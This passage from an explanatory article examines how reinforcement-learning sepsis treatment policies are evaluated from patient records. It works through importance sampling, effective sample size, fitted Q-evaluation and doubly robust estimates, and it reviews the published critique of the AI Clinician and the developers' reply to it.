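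The departure may also be an error, like the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended for the sickest patients. The certainty of the evidence behind the guideline's recommendation helps show which explanation is more likely. A policy that preferred dopamine to norepinephrine would contradict high-certainty evidence from trials, so the best guess would be a mistake in the data or the reward. A policy that gave vasopressors before fluid would contradict a recommendation with very low certainty, so the guideline would be little reason to reject it. Either disagreement can justify a closer look or a trial, but not a change in treatment.

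Agreement is also weak evidence because the doctors in the records were often following guidelines themselves. If they followed a recommendation in 85% of similar cases, a policy that copies the most common action follows it in all of them, whether or not it helps patients. Researchers can also build agreement into the reward. OVISS gave a point for bringing a low MAP back to 65, so a policy that restores MAP to 65 does so partly because it was rewarded for it. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) includes changes in MAP, lactate and SOFA among its possible rewards. If the weight on MAP is positive, a rise from 80 to 85 adds as much reward as one from 60 to 65, so a policy could learn to raise MAP well past the recommended target.

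Agreement between a learned policy and a guideline would count for more if the doctors in the records had no such guideline to follow. The AI Clinician's training data end in 2012, long before guidelines set a lower blood pressure target for older patients. Researchers could check whether, at a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg, a policy learned from those data gives less norepinephrine to patients over 65 than to younger ones.

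## Estimating a policy's value from other treatment decisions

Even if a policy agrees with every guideline, the number of patients who would survive under it is unknown. Researchers estimate this by off-policy evaluation (OPE), which uses data produced by one policy to estimate the value of another. The policy being evaluated is the target policy, written π below, and the doctors' policy is the behaviour policy, written μ. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 was an OPE estimate.

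### Reweighting a single decision

Suppose doctors gave fluid to 80 of 100 similar patients, and 60 of those 80 survived. Of the 20 who got no fluid, 12 survived. A new policy would give fluid to only half of such patients. To match that split, each patient who got fluid is counted as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a patient, and each one who didn't is counted as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 patients. Estimated survival under the new policy is then (60 × 0.625 + 12 × 2.5)/100 = 67.5%, halfway between the survival rates of 75% with fluid and 60% without.

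This method is called importance sampling. It works because multiplying and dividing by μ changes nothing:

V = Σₐ π(a | s) E[R | s, a] = Σₐ μ(a | s) w E[R | s, a], where w = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

The right-hand side is the average of w × R over patients whom doctors treated, so researchers can calculate it from records. The method requires overlap: for each kind of patient, doctors must sometimes have taken the actions the target policy recommends. Otherwise, calculating w would mean dividing by zero. The method also requires that no unmeasured confounder influenced both treatment and outcome. If the 20 patients without fluid were healthier from the start in ways nobody recorded, the 60% is too high.

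### Reweighting whole stays

Over a whole stay, the probability of a record is a product of the probabilities of each action and each response by the patient. The responses have the same probabilities whoever chose the actions, so they cancel when one policy's product is divided by the other's. Only the actions remain:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Plain importance sampling averages w × G over all n patients, where G is a patient's total reward. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead:

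V_WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here are five invented patients with two decisions each. The target policy is a deterministic tree, so π is 1 for the action the tree recommends and 0 for the others.

| Patient | Doctors' probability of the recorded actions | Does the tree recommend them? | Weight | Reward |
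|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | both | 4 | −100 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.5 | both | 2.5 | +100 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.1 | both | 20 | +100 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.8 | first only | 0 | +100 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.9 | neither | 0 | −100 |

The weighted rewards add up to −400 + 250 + 2,000 = 1,850. Plain importance sampling divides this by five and gets 370, although no policy can be worth more than 100. WIS divides by 26.5 and gets 69.8. The ESS is 26.5²/422.25, or about 1.7. Patient 3 accounts for three quarters of the total weight. If that patient had died, the WIS estimate would be −81.

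WIS is a weighted average of real outcomes, so its estimate always stays within the range of possible outcomes. But it is biased in small samples, although the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Gottesman and colleagues found that unweighted estimates for a sepsis policy were wrong by many orders of magnitude. They take this as a reason to distrust the weighted estimates too, because both use the same few patients.

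### Why long stays leave few patients

The effective sample size (ESS) falls with each additional decision. If doctors' choices match a deterministic tree half the time at each step, independently of the other steps, only 1 patient in 64 is treated as the tree recommends for six steps. The following table applies this calculation to 2,297 patients, the size of the test set in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. Treatment sequences in that paper typically had six four-hour steps, and those in the AI Clinician had at most eighteen.

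| Agreement at each step | Patients who match for 6 steps | Patients who match for 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 602 | 41 |
| 90% | 1,221 | 345 |

If doctors agreed with the tree 50% of the time, independently at each step, researchers would need about 262,000 patients to expect one whose treatment matched the tree at all eighteen steps. In practice, a doctor who agrees with the tree at one step will often agree at the next, so somewhat more patients may match than this calculation predicts.

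Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had been treated exactly as the learned policy recommended. Those patients had stays of 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer decisions to match. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of six steps.

Finer time steps make the problem worse by adding decisions. A 24-hour record contains six decisions with four-hour steps and 24 with one-hour steps. If rewards come throughout the stay, researchers can reduce the variance by weighting each reward by only the decisions that preceded it. This doesn't help when the only reward is for survival at the end, because every decision precedes it.

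### A random policy with the highest score

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* uses weighted importance sampling (WIS) to estimate the value of the most-common-action policy and several alternatives. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, without discounting. The estimates come from 50 random splits of the data, and the reported range covers the middle half of the results.

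| Policy | Estimated value | Range | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed care | 71.6 | 70.7–72.2 | 2,297 |
| Most common action | 74.1 | 66.8–82.9 | 64 |
| Two most common actions | 74.6 | 72.0–79.4 | 278 |
| Three most common actions | 75.1 | 73.7–76.6 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the two most common | 80.7 | 75.7–93.9 | 15.5 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 68.5–95.5 | 6.9 |
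| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 34.4–85.2 | 6.5 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3–88.2 | 19.3 |
| Q-learning on clustered states | 86.0 | 80.3–92.3 | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 70.9–98.9 | 1.7 |
| Random | 97.9 | 59.7–99.6 | 1.6 |

The estimates for random treatment are unreliable because their ESS (last column) is 1.6, which means that one or two patients determine each estimate. Read literally, they imply that choosing treatments at random would save 99% of patients, while doctors saved 86%. They are this high because most patients in the records survived. If each estimate depended on a single patient picked by chance, it would be +100 in 86% of splits and −100 in the other 14%, whatever the policy recommended. The median would be 100, but the mean would be about 72, the same as for observed care.

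The figure of 97.9 is probably a median, although the paper calls its figures averages. A quarter of the estimates were 59.7 or lower and none could exceed 100, so the mean could be at most about 90. A median does not show the effect of the splits in which the dominant patient died.

Deep Q-learning's score of 89.3 has almost the same ESS as the random policy's score, so it is hardly more reliable. The most-common-action tree has a much higher ESS, but it scores only 2.5 points above observed care, or about 1 percentage point of survival. With 64 equally weighted patients and 87% survival, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with a benefit, no effect or some harm.

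Allowing the three most common actions raises the ESS to 629, and the range no longer overlaps with that of observed care. But the 50 splits reuse the same patients, so this is weaker evidence than 50 separate studies. The policy also departs from current practice only by dropping uncommon treatments. If doctors used those treatments mainly for patients who were doing badly in ways the records don't show, dropping them would raise the policy's estimated value without helping patients.

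The method did better in rheumatoid arthritis, which the researchers also studied. Patients typically had four decisions with eight possible treatments, and doctors often continued the previous treatment. The most-common-action policy had an ESS of 406 out of about 780, and its estimated value was clearly separated from that of observed care (0.7 against −1.1). But a random policy had an estimated value of 1.7, again with an ESS close to 1.

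### How the sickest patients drop out

The weights can also raise a policy's estimated value when the policy treats the sickest patients in a way that doctors never would. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill with 95% survival, and 100 are critically ill with 40% survival. Doctors give every critically ill patient a vasopressor. The target policy withholds it from them but treats the mildly ill exactly as doctors do.

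| | Patients | Survival in the records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 900 | 95% | 1 |
| Critically ill | 100 | 40% | 0 |
| Doctors' result | 1,000 | 89.5% | |
| WIS estimate for the new policy | 900 | 95% | |

The policy seems to raise survival by 5.5 points, but many of the patients it leaves untreated would probably die without the drug. The estimate excludes them because the records contain no such patients who went untreated. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe the same danger. Most of the negative rewards come from patients who died, so the estimate for an agent that never treats critical patients would omit most of those rewards. Gottesman and colleagues saw a version of this problem with a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors.

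The ESS in the example is 900 out of 1,000, which looks excellent despite the problem. A better check uses the patients' condition before the first decision, which no policy can affect. After weighting, about 10% of patients should still be critically ill at the start, but here none are. The average weight of 0.9 is also a warning sign, because it should be close to 1. Researchers could report both figures, using SOFA or lactate at the start of the stay to measure severity.

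### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids weights by training a model to predict the target policy's value. It repeats the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

until the scores settle, then averages the scores of the target policy's actions over patients' first states. Q-learning assumes the best action in the next state, whereas FQE assumes the action that the target policy would take. Suppose a doctor continued norepinephrine where the tree would have stopped it, and the model scores stopping at 40. With a discount factor of 0.99, the preceding action then gets a score of 39.6, even if the real patient later died.

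FQE can therefore learn from every recorded step, including those of patients whose later treatment differed from the policy's. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* describes it as more stable than importance weighting when a policy departs far from what clinicians do. But FQE assumes that the states are memoryless and that the model predicts correctly for actions doctors rarely took. In the example above, the only patients who went without a vasopressor were mildly ill, and nearly all of them survived. The model may predict that critically ill patients would do well without the drug too, which would again make the policy look better than it is.

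Gottesman and colleagues calculated a related estimate from a model of the transitions between 750 states and found that it was much too high. With their discount factor of 0.95 and stays of 13 steps, a policy that saved everyone would be worth about 50. The estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays less than half as long.

### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

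Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions and ρₜ is the weight for that single step. Suppose the model predicts 60 for the tree's action at the last decision, and doctors choose that action a quarter of the time, so the weight is 4. A patient who got it and survived contributes 60 + 4 × (100 − 60) = 220, and one who got it and died contributes 60 + 4 × (−100 − 60) = −580. Patients who got something else contribute 60. If 80% of patients survive under the tree's action, the large contributions also average 60, and the correction leaves an accurate prediction unchanged.

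This is the same double robustness as in T-RL, and it offers no protection when both the model and the treatment probabilities are wrong. The weights still multiply over the stay, so the variance shrinks only to the extent that the model predicts well. Gottesman and colleagues found that weighted doubly robust estimates favoured their learned policy, but they warned that the model's optimistic bias carried over into these estimates. The apparent advantage disappeared when they used weights without a model.

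*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on MIMIC-III sepsis data, which included naive baselines such as a random policy. With a reward based on an early-warning score, observed care was worth −4.39, where higher is better. One naive baseline scored −3.78 by weighted importance sampling (WIS), above every learned policy. By the doubly robust method, all ten policies scored between −1.55 and −0.14, so even the naive ones seemed far better than doctors. Luo and colleagues recommend such baselines as an easy check, because if a policy that ignores the patient scores higher than doctors, the estimator is probably at fault.

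### When the estimators disagree

Recent results still show large disagreements. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested a policy in which a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight doses and a separate network picks one by its estimated value. They estimated values on 500 MIMIC-III patients, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death.

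| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| Q-network | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Language model, imitation only | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| Language model with value-based choice | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Doctors (estimated policy) | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The random policy's estimated value of −1.50 is impossible, since a policy under which every patient died could not score below −1. The imitation policy is meant to copy doctors' decisions, and FQE values it about as highly as the doctors' own policy, but the doubly robust estimate puts it far below theirs, with an interval from −0.37 to 1.41.

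Pei and colleagues' own policy beats the doctors' by both methods. They treat agreement between the two as more informative than either alone, because one suffers from variance and the other from extrapolation. That is reasonable, but the methods are not independent, since the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted Q-values. The two estimates also differ in the size of the benefit. For stays of this length, 0.88 corresponds to roughly 98% survival and 0.69 to 87%, while about 85% of the patients actually survived. The higher figure is as hard to believe as the AI Clinician's. Pei and colleagues acknowledge a low ESS for every policy that departs from their estimate of the doctors' policy. They limited each step's weight to between 1/20 and 20, which changed almost half of the weights. At a second hospital, the advantage over doctors was smaller and its interval included zero.

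*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, a 2026 paper, reports that its policy outperformed the doctors' under weighted importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and a weighted doubly robust estimate. All three methods use the same records, so a missing variable or a poor reward could make all three estimates misleading.

Simulating patients can give a more plausible ranking, with random treatment last. In *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), simulations for MIMIC-III sepsis patients gave values of −8.27 for a random policy, −5.59 for doctors and −5.33 for the best learned policy. But the discount factor was 0.7, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3% of its size, and the comparison mostly concerns short-term effects.

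A simulator also needs a rule for actions that its records do not cover well. In the ICU-Sepsis model, only 2,238 of 17,825 combinations of state and action have enough records. By default, the model gives any other action the average effect of the well-recorded actions in that state. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compared this rule with one under which every poorly recorded action leads to death. Under the second rule, survival fell from 78% to 1% for a random policy and from 78% to 42% for the doctors' own policy.

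Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range of values for each policy. The deadly rule gives the lower end, and the averaging rule gives the upper end, provided that rare actions are no better than the usual ones. Without that assumption, they could settle only 6.6% of the comparisons involving a policy that uses rare actions. Among their 19 fixed policies, they could not show that any was better than the doctors' policy, or even the random one. A policy that uses only well-recorded actions has the same value under both rules, although that value still depends on how accurately the model describes those actions.

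### Guessing what doctors would have done

Importance weights depend on how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. These probabilities are unknown, so researchers estimate them with another model, and small probabilities are the hardest to estimate accurately. Suppose doctors gave some dose in 22 of 440 similar decisions, or 5%. The true probability could be 3% or 7%, so the correct weight for that step could be 33 or 14 instead of 20. These errors multiply across steps. If the model understates every probability by 10% for one patient and is correct for another, the first patient's weight relative to the second's will be 1.9 times too large after six steps and 6.7 times too large after eighteen.

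Luo and colleagues found that their model of doctors' behaviour made its largest errors where it predicted small probabilities, which produce large weights. They then recalibrated the model, a standard way to bring predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies. Recalibration pushed more probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger. Some naive baselines still scored above the doctors.

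### Choosing the policy with the luckiest estimate

Researchers often train many policies and keep the one with the highest estimated value. That estimate is too high on average, because selecting the highest estimate favors policies whose values were overestimated by chance. If 500 policies were equally good and each estimate had an independent standard error of 8 points, roughly that of the most-common-action tree, the highest estimate would be about 25 points too high. Policies tested on the same patients have correlated errors, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

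A final test on new patients, like the AI Clinician's, removes this bias from the reported value. But the test cannot correct a poor choice of policy, and if the final estimate has a low ESS, it may still be too high or too low by chance.

Alif and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a sepsis simulator whose dynamics they knew. They built an estimated model from 2,000 simulated stays to compare policies. In the estimated model, five learning methods scored between 0.444 and 0.453, and a sixth scored 0.440. In the simulator itself, the sixth scored 0.431, higher than all five others, which scored between 0.364 and 0.422. Alif and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors in the estimated model. The policies planned with that model probably inherited its optimistic bias.

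### Counting overlap leaf by leaf

With a tree, anyone can count how often doctors gave the recommended treatment in each leaf. The following counts for the three-leaf tree from the first section are invented.

| Leaf | Recorded decisions | Doctors gave the recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| MAP below 65 | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| MAP 65 or above, lactate above 2 | 2,000 | 500 (25%) |
| MAP 65 or above, lactate 2 or below | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) |

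If the first count were 3 instead of 300, a doctor would know that the records contain almost no evidence about this treatment for patients with low blood pressure. Researchers could then change that leaf to a more common treatment without changing the rest of the tree. A neural network has no leaves, so they would have to choose their own groups of patients before counting.

The most-common-action policy has this safeguard built in. The most common of 25 actions must account for at least 4% of choices, so no single step can multiply a patient's weight by more than 25. A tree distilled from a Q-network has no such limit, because the network may select a dose that doctors almost never gave.

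Even a leaf with a large count can lack evidence about some of its patients. The 300 patients in the first leaf might all have had a MAP between 60 and 64, while doctors gave everyone below 50 a much higher dose. The leaf would then have 30% agreement but no evidence about the patients in most danger. Researchers therefore also need to check severity within each leaf, using variables that the tree does not split on.

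Long stays remain a problem even when every leaf has good overlap. A patient who spends two steps in each of the three leaves has a 0.3² × 0.25² × 0.8² chance of matching the tree throughout, or about 1 in 280. Adding more actions to each leaf, as the policies with two or three common treatments do, keeps more patients in the estimate. But it brings the policy closer to what doctors already do, so there is less improvement to detect.

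## What re-analyses of the AI Clinician found

In their paper on the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the value of a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. In most of their 500 runs, it scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues suspected a fault in the model or its evaluation because of this result, and published an early critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They did not yet have the developers' code, so they rebuilt the system from the published description. Komorowski and colleagues replied in a 2019 follow-up.

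| | AI Clinician | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17,083 admissions with sepsis | 5,366 patients with sepsis who all received both fluids and vasopressors |
| Time step | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Mortality | 18.9% | 40% |

Jeter and colleagues chose patients who had received both treatments so that everyone in the test needed treatment. The reply objects that knowing when to start a treatment is one of the hardest decisions in medicine, and that this cohort leaves out patients whose doctors decided against it. The objection is sound, and the selection also depends on treatments given later in the stay, which nobody knows about at the first decision. The rebuilt version used different patients, time steps and code, so it can show what may go wrong in a policy of this type, but not what the published policy recommends.

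### A no-treatment policy that beat the doctors

Both sides agree that the no-treatment policy scored so well because weighted importance sampling (WIS) can evaluate it only on patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. Jeter and colleagues argue that the same bias raised the AI Clinician's score, because its estimate left out the deaths of very sick patients.

Komorowski and colleagues deny this. They point out that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it hardly resembles a policy of no treatment. The doctors' policy is closer to no treatment, yet it had the lowest value of the three policies.

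This argument is based on average doses, but the bias depends on which patients get which dose. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 100 are critically ill, and doctors give a vasopressor to 90 of the mildly ill patients and all of the critically ill ones. A policy that gives the drug to every mildly ill patient and no critically ill patient would use it far more than the doctors did, but its value would be estimated only from the 90 mildly ill patients who received the drug.

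Other learned policies have shown a similar pattern. In *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues found that their Q-networks were five to seven times more likely than doctors to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5. In the sickest patients, doctors commonly gave the highest doses of both treatments, while the networks rarely did. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave no treatment about 25% of the time, and every learned policy made that choice less often. A policy that treats patients often may therefore still undertreat the sickest. These were different policies, so the AI Clinician may not share this fault. To rule it out, its developers would have to report how sick the patients behind its estimate were, which they did not do in their reply.

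Jeter and colleagues also blame importance sampling for what the policy learned. This is mostly a mistake, because the developers used importance sampling only to choose among the finished policies and estimate the value of the one they chose. A reluctance to treat the sickest patients could arise earlier, from the patient records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls it a core problem of the field that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the record captures only in part.

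### One patient left untreated

The best rebuilt policy had an estimated value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors, a difference that corresponds to about 30% mortality instead of 40%. Jeter and colleagues plotted a learned policy's recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, but the policy recommended neither fluid nor a vasopressor. They concluded that the policy had failed to learn how blood pressure relates to the need for treatment.

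Komorowski and colleagues call the example cherry-picked and note that it comes from a different model. They also note that the patient's doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which is very unusual. In their reply, they suggest that outside circumstances explain this and that the patient perhaps did not belong in the training data.

One patient is not enough to show how often a policy makes errors, and doctors may have had a good reason to accept this patient's low pressure. But the example shows that a policy with a high estimated value can recommend something that looks dangerous. To address the dispute, researchers needed to count all the steps with low MAP in which the published policy recommends no treatment, and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions in the same steps.

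Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed the AI Clinician's safety more systematically, in part by defining four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation. Three of the six authors had worked on the original system, so this was partly the developers' own test. Because the hazards are explicit, other researchers can test any policy against them, including a decision tree. However, a hazard test can detect only the errors its designers thought of, so a policy could avoid all four hazards and still choose worse doses than doctors in ordinary cases.

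### Survival as the only reward

The AI Clinician's only reward came at the end of a stay. Jeter and colleagues argue that this kept it from learning the link between blood pressure and treatment, and that it might give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reply that doctors trying to improve blood pressure and urine output often give too much fluid, which reduces long-term survival. They also defend low doses of vasopressor for patients who are not in shock, as a way of avoiding excess fluid.

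Survival is the better goal, and an algorithm rewarded for survival can still learn that low blood pressure is dangerous, because leaving it untreated would score badly if that led to more deaths. But a single late reward gives a weak signal. Lu and colleagues found that policies trained on long-term rewards varied much more between random starts than policies trained on short-term ones. Rewarding blood pressure would reduce this variation, though the policy might then raise the pressure without helping the patient.

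The reply's defence of early vasopressors is weaker. It cites a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine improved control of shock. But shock control is itself a short-term measure, and the trial studied patients with septic shock, not patients with normal blood pressure. A later trial, ARISE FLUIDS, found no increase in days alive and out of hospital with earlier vasopressors.

### Importance plots

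Komorowski and colleagues trained random forests to support their claim that the policy was interpretable. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. One set of forests predicted whether doctors gave a drug, and another predicted whether the AI Clinician would have given it. The researchers then ranked the patient variables by how much they contributed to each prediction.

The reply concedes that such a ranking does not explain individual doses. Jeter and colleagues also claim that the rankings for the doctors and the AI Clinician should be essentially identical, and that any differences come from randomness in the method. The reply is right to disagree, because the two policies sometimes make different choices, so models that predict them can rely on different variables.

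Like Gross's ranking, these plots don't show the direction of each effect. Suppose one policy gives a vasopressor whenever MAP is below 65, and another gives it whenever MAP is 65 or above. Both policies depend only on MAP, so their plots would look the same, although the second policy is dangerous.

The plots rank variables separately for doctors and the AI Clinician, so they do not show what drives the disagreement between the two, although both sides also describe them that way. If doctors started vasopressors at a MAP of 65 and the policy at 75, MAP would come first in both plots and would also account for every disagreement. A model trained to predict where the two policies differ would be more informative.

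### Why a matching average proves little

Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the AI Clinician's transition model fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues answered with the simulation described earlier, which reproduced the 22.5% mortality in the data almost exactly. The average stay was also close, at 14.51 steps against 14.42.

A model that ignored the patient's condition entirely could match both averages. Take 1,000 stays with 14,420 steps in total, of which 225 end in death and 775 in survival. If the model has only one state, each step ends in death with a probability of 225/14,420, or 1.56%, and in survival with a probability of 5.37%. The simulated results are then

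Mortality = 1.56 / (1.56 + 5.37) ≈ 22.5%

Average stay = 1 / (0.0156 + 0.0537) ≈ 14.4 steps

This model cannot distinguish a patient in shock from one who is nearly well, and it contains no information about which dose is better. Matching the averages helps catch programming errors, but it does not test recommendations for individual patients. To test those, researchers would at least have to compare predicted and actual results within each state and for each treatment, using patients outside the training data. Even then, patients who received different treatments might differ in ways the records do not show.

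The reply's figures suggest that the model also fitted the spread of stay lengths poorly. The simulation consisted of 1,000 batches of 2,500 stays, and the average length of stay had a standard deviation of 0.23 steps, apparently between batches. An average of 2,500 stays varies one fiftieth as much as individual stays do, so the simulated stays would have had a standard deviation of about 11.5 steps, compared with 3.75 for real stays. Some simulated patients must therefore have stayed well beyond the 18 steps that a record could contain.

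The reply also overstates the finding that in 513 states, doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time. It describes these states as over two thirds "of the time", but they are two thirds of the states. Some states contain many more patients than others, so the share of actual decisions could be higher or lower. The figure shows that the policy rarely recommends treatments doctors never used, but not that the few patients who received the recommended dose were similar to other patients in the same state.

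### The second database

The final test of the AI Clinician used records from other hospitals, and Jeter and colleagues question how much it proves. The analysis used only 2.3% of the data in the Philips database, and about half of the patients were excluded at the first stage because of missing data. Komorowski and colleagues explain that many hospitals did not record infusion rates as they changed. They also found more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions, and excluded any hospital whose data they doubted. These exclusions were a sensible way to get accurate doses, but they limited the test to hospitals with unusually detailed records.

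Another dispute concerns plots of mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses. In the Boston test data, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than recommended, but in the Philips data a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres made no difference. The reply attributes part of this discrepancy to noise, since the Boston test set had only 3,417 patients and the Philips set had about 80,000. It also reveals a flaw in the original plots, which averaged the gap over a stay, so a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

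Komorowski and colleagues drew new plots that add up the gaps between recommended and given doses without letting them cancel. These plots, though, can make a policy that has learned nothing look good. Suppose a policy recommends 250 mL to everyone. Doctors give 250 mL to moderately ill patients, of whom 10% die, and 1,500 mL to severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. Mortality is lowest among patients whose dose matched the recommendation, even if the doctors gave every patient the ideal dose.

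Evidence from intensive-care units may not carry over to an emergency department, where patients are usually earlier in their treatment. Evaluations of these policies may not hold in other settings or as practice changes, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

### Small changes, different doses

Lu and colleagues measured how much a sepsis policy depends on choices that its developers could reasonably have made differently, though they did not test the AI Clinician itself. They trained Q-networks on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients with the usual 25 actions. Their baseline used one-hour steps, a summary of the patient's full history and a reward for short-term improvement in the predicted risk of death. They changed one or more of these choices and compared how often the new policies recommended each dose.

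| Change | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Omit past treatment | Vasopressor use rises 1.6 to 1.8 times, fluid use 1.7 to 3.1 times |
| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more frequent, fluid alone 34% less frequent |
| Four-hour steps, with a different network summarising the history | Fluid use rises 20%, and use of the highest fluid dose more than doubles |
| Long-term reward | High fluid doses more frequent; one version gives the highest dose 40% of the time |
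| Different random start | Similar estimated value, but different use of vasopressors |

Lu and colleagues explain the first result by noting that doctors tend to withhold further treatment from patients who have already had a lot, and that these patients often do badly. If the state omits past treatment, their poor outcomes make withholding treatment look harmful, so the policy learns to treat too much. The AI Clinician's states include past treatment, which should reduce this problem.

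The results for the history networks are harder to explain. The two types, LSTM and GRU, are similar in design, and there is no clinical reason to prefer either, yet longer steps led to more vasopressor with one and more fluid with the other. The differences between random starts are just as troubling, because the estimated values gave no good reason to choose one policy over another. The comparison may understate the differences, since two policies can recommend each dose equally often but for different patients.

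Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many versions and asking experts to assess them. Each could be a single rule, such as what to do for patients with low MAP who have already received a lot of fluid. Agreement across versions would show that the rule does not depend on an arbitrary modelling choice, but it would not rule out a bias that all the versions share because they learned from the same records.

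Jeter and colleagues also objected that four-hour steps hide rapid changes in blood pressure. The diabetes simulations in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* support this concern.

### Giving everyone the highest dose

Luo and colleagues examined how much the ranking of policies depends on how they are evaluated. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients and with three rewards, and repeated the work with five random seeds. Their data preparation mostly followed the AI Clinician's. The table gives some results for the reward based on an early-warning score. Under that reward, the doctors' treatment had a value of −4.39.

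| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Random | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |

Giving everyone the highest doses of both treatments scored slightly worse than the doctors' care by weighted importance sampling (WIS), but far better by the doubly robust method, which ranked it second among all ten policies. Giving no treatment also scored slightly worse than the doctors' care by WIS, although it had usually scored better in the AI Clinician's evaluation. The two studies used different rewards and versions of the data, so the well-known anomaly of no treatment outscoring doctors depends on how researchers set up the test.

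Deep Q-learning had the best doubly robust score but rarely chose the doctors' doses. Its F1 score for agreement with the doctors was 0.06, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for imitation. With so little agreement, the records contain hardly any direct evidence that the policy is better than the doctors, though it could be.

The best method also changed with the reward. Deep Q-learning ranked first most often when the reward was based on the early-warning score, and conservative Q-learning did when it was based on survival. When the reward was based on SOFA and lactate, imitation ranked first more often than any reinforcement-learning policy. Two papers using the same patients could therefore reach different conclusions if each reported only one reward and one estimator.

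Luo and colleagues see more promise in some groups of patients. Among those whose early-warning scores fell quickly but fluctuated a lot, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 by WIS, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. But nobody can identify this group at the start of treatment, because membership depends on how patients later respond. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work group patients by their initial condition, which would avoid the problem.

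### Which faults a tree would have exposed

If the rebuilt policy had been a small tree, Jeter and colleagues would not have needed to plot individual patients to find the missing treatment. A leaf that gave no fluid or vasopressor when MAP was below 65 would have been obvious, as would one that gave vasopressors at normal pressure. The importance plots would also have been unnecessary, because a tree shows the direction and threshold of every split. Readers could also have noticed some errors in the inputs. Luo and colleagues removed the four-hour fluid dose from their patient states because it was also part of the action. A tree that used this variable to choose the fluid dose would have shown the overlap.

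A doctor reading the tree might not have been able to tell whether the recommendation was wrong. If the leaf for low blood pressure contained many patients whose doctors had accepted a low MAP for good reason, "no treatment" could suit some patients in the leaf and endanger others. The doctor would know which rule to question, but would still need to know which patients were in the leaf.

A decision tree would not have revealed other faults. The no-treatment policy is the simplest possible tree, with a single leaf, and its score was still inflated. A tree also does not show that a different random start would have produced another tree with a similar estimated value. Lu and colleagues had to retrain the policy to find this instability. A reader also cannot tell from a threshold such as "MAP below 65" whether the number is a four-hour average that hides a brief collapse in blood pressure,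 or whether the sickest patients received more treatment for reasons missing from the records.

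## Letting clinicians inspect the evidence behind a recommendation

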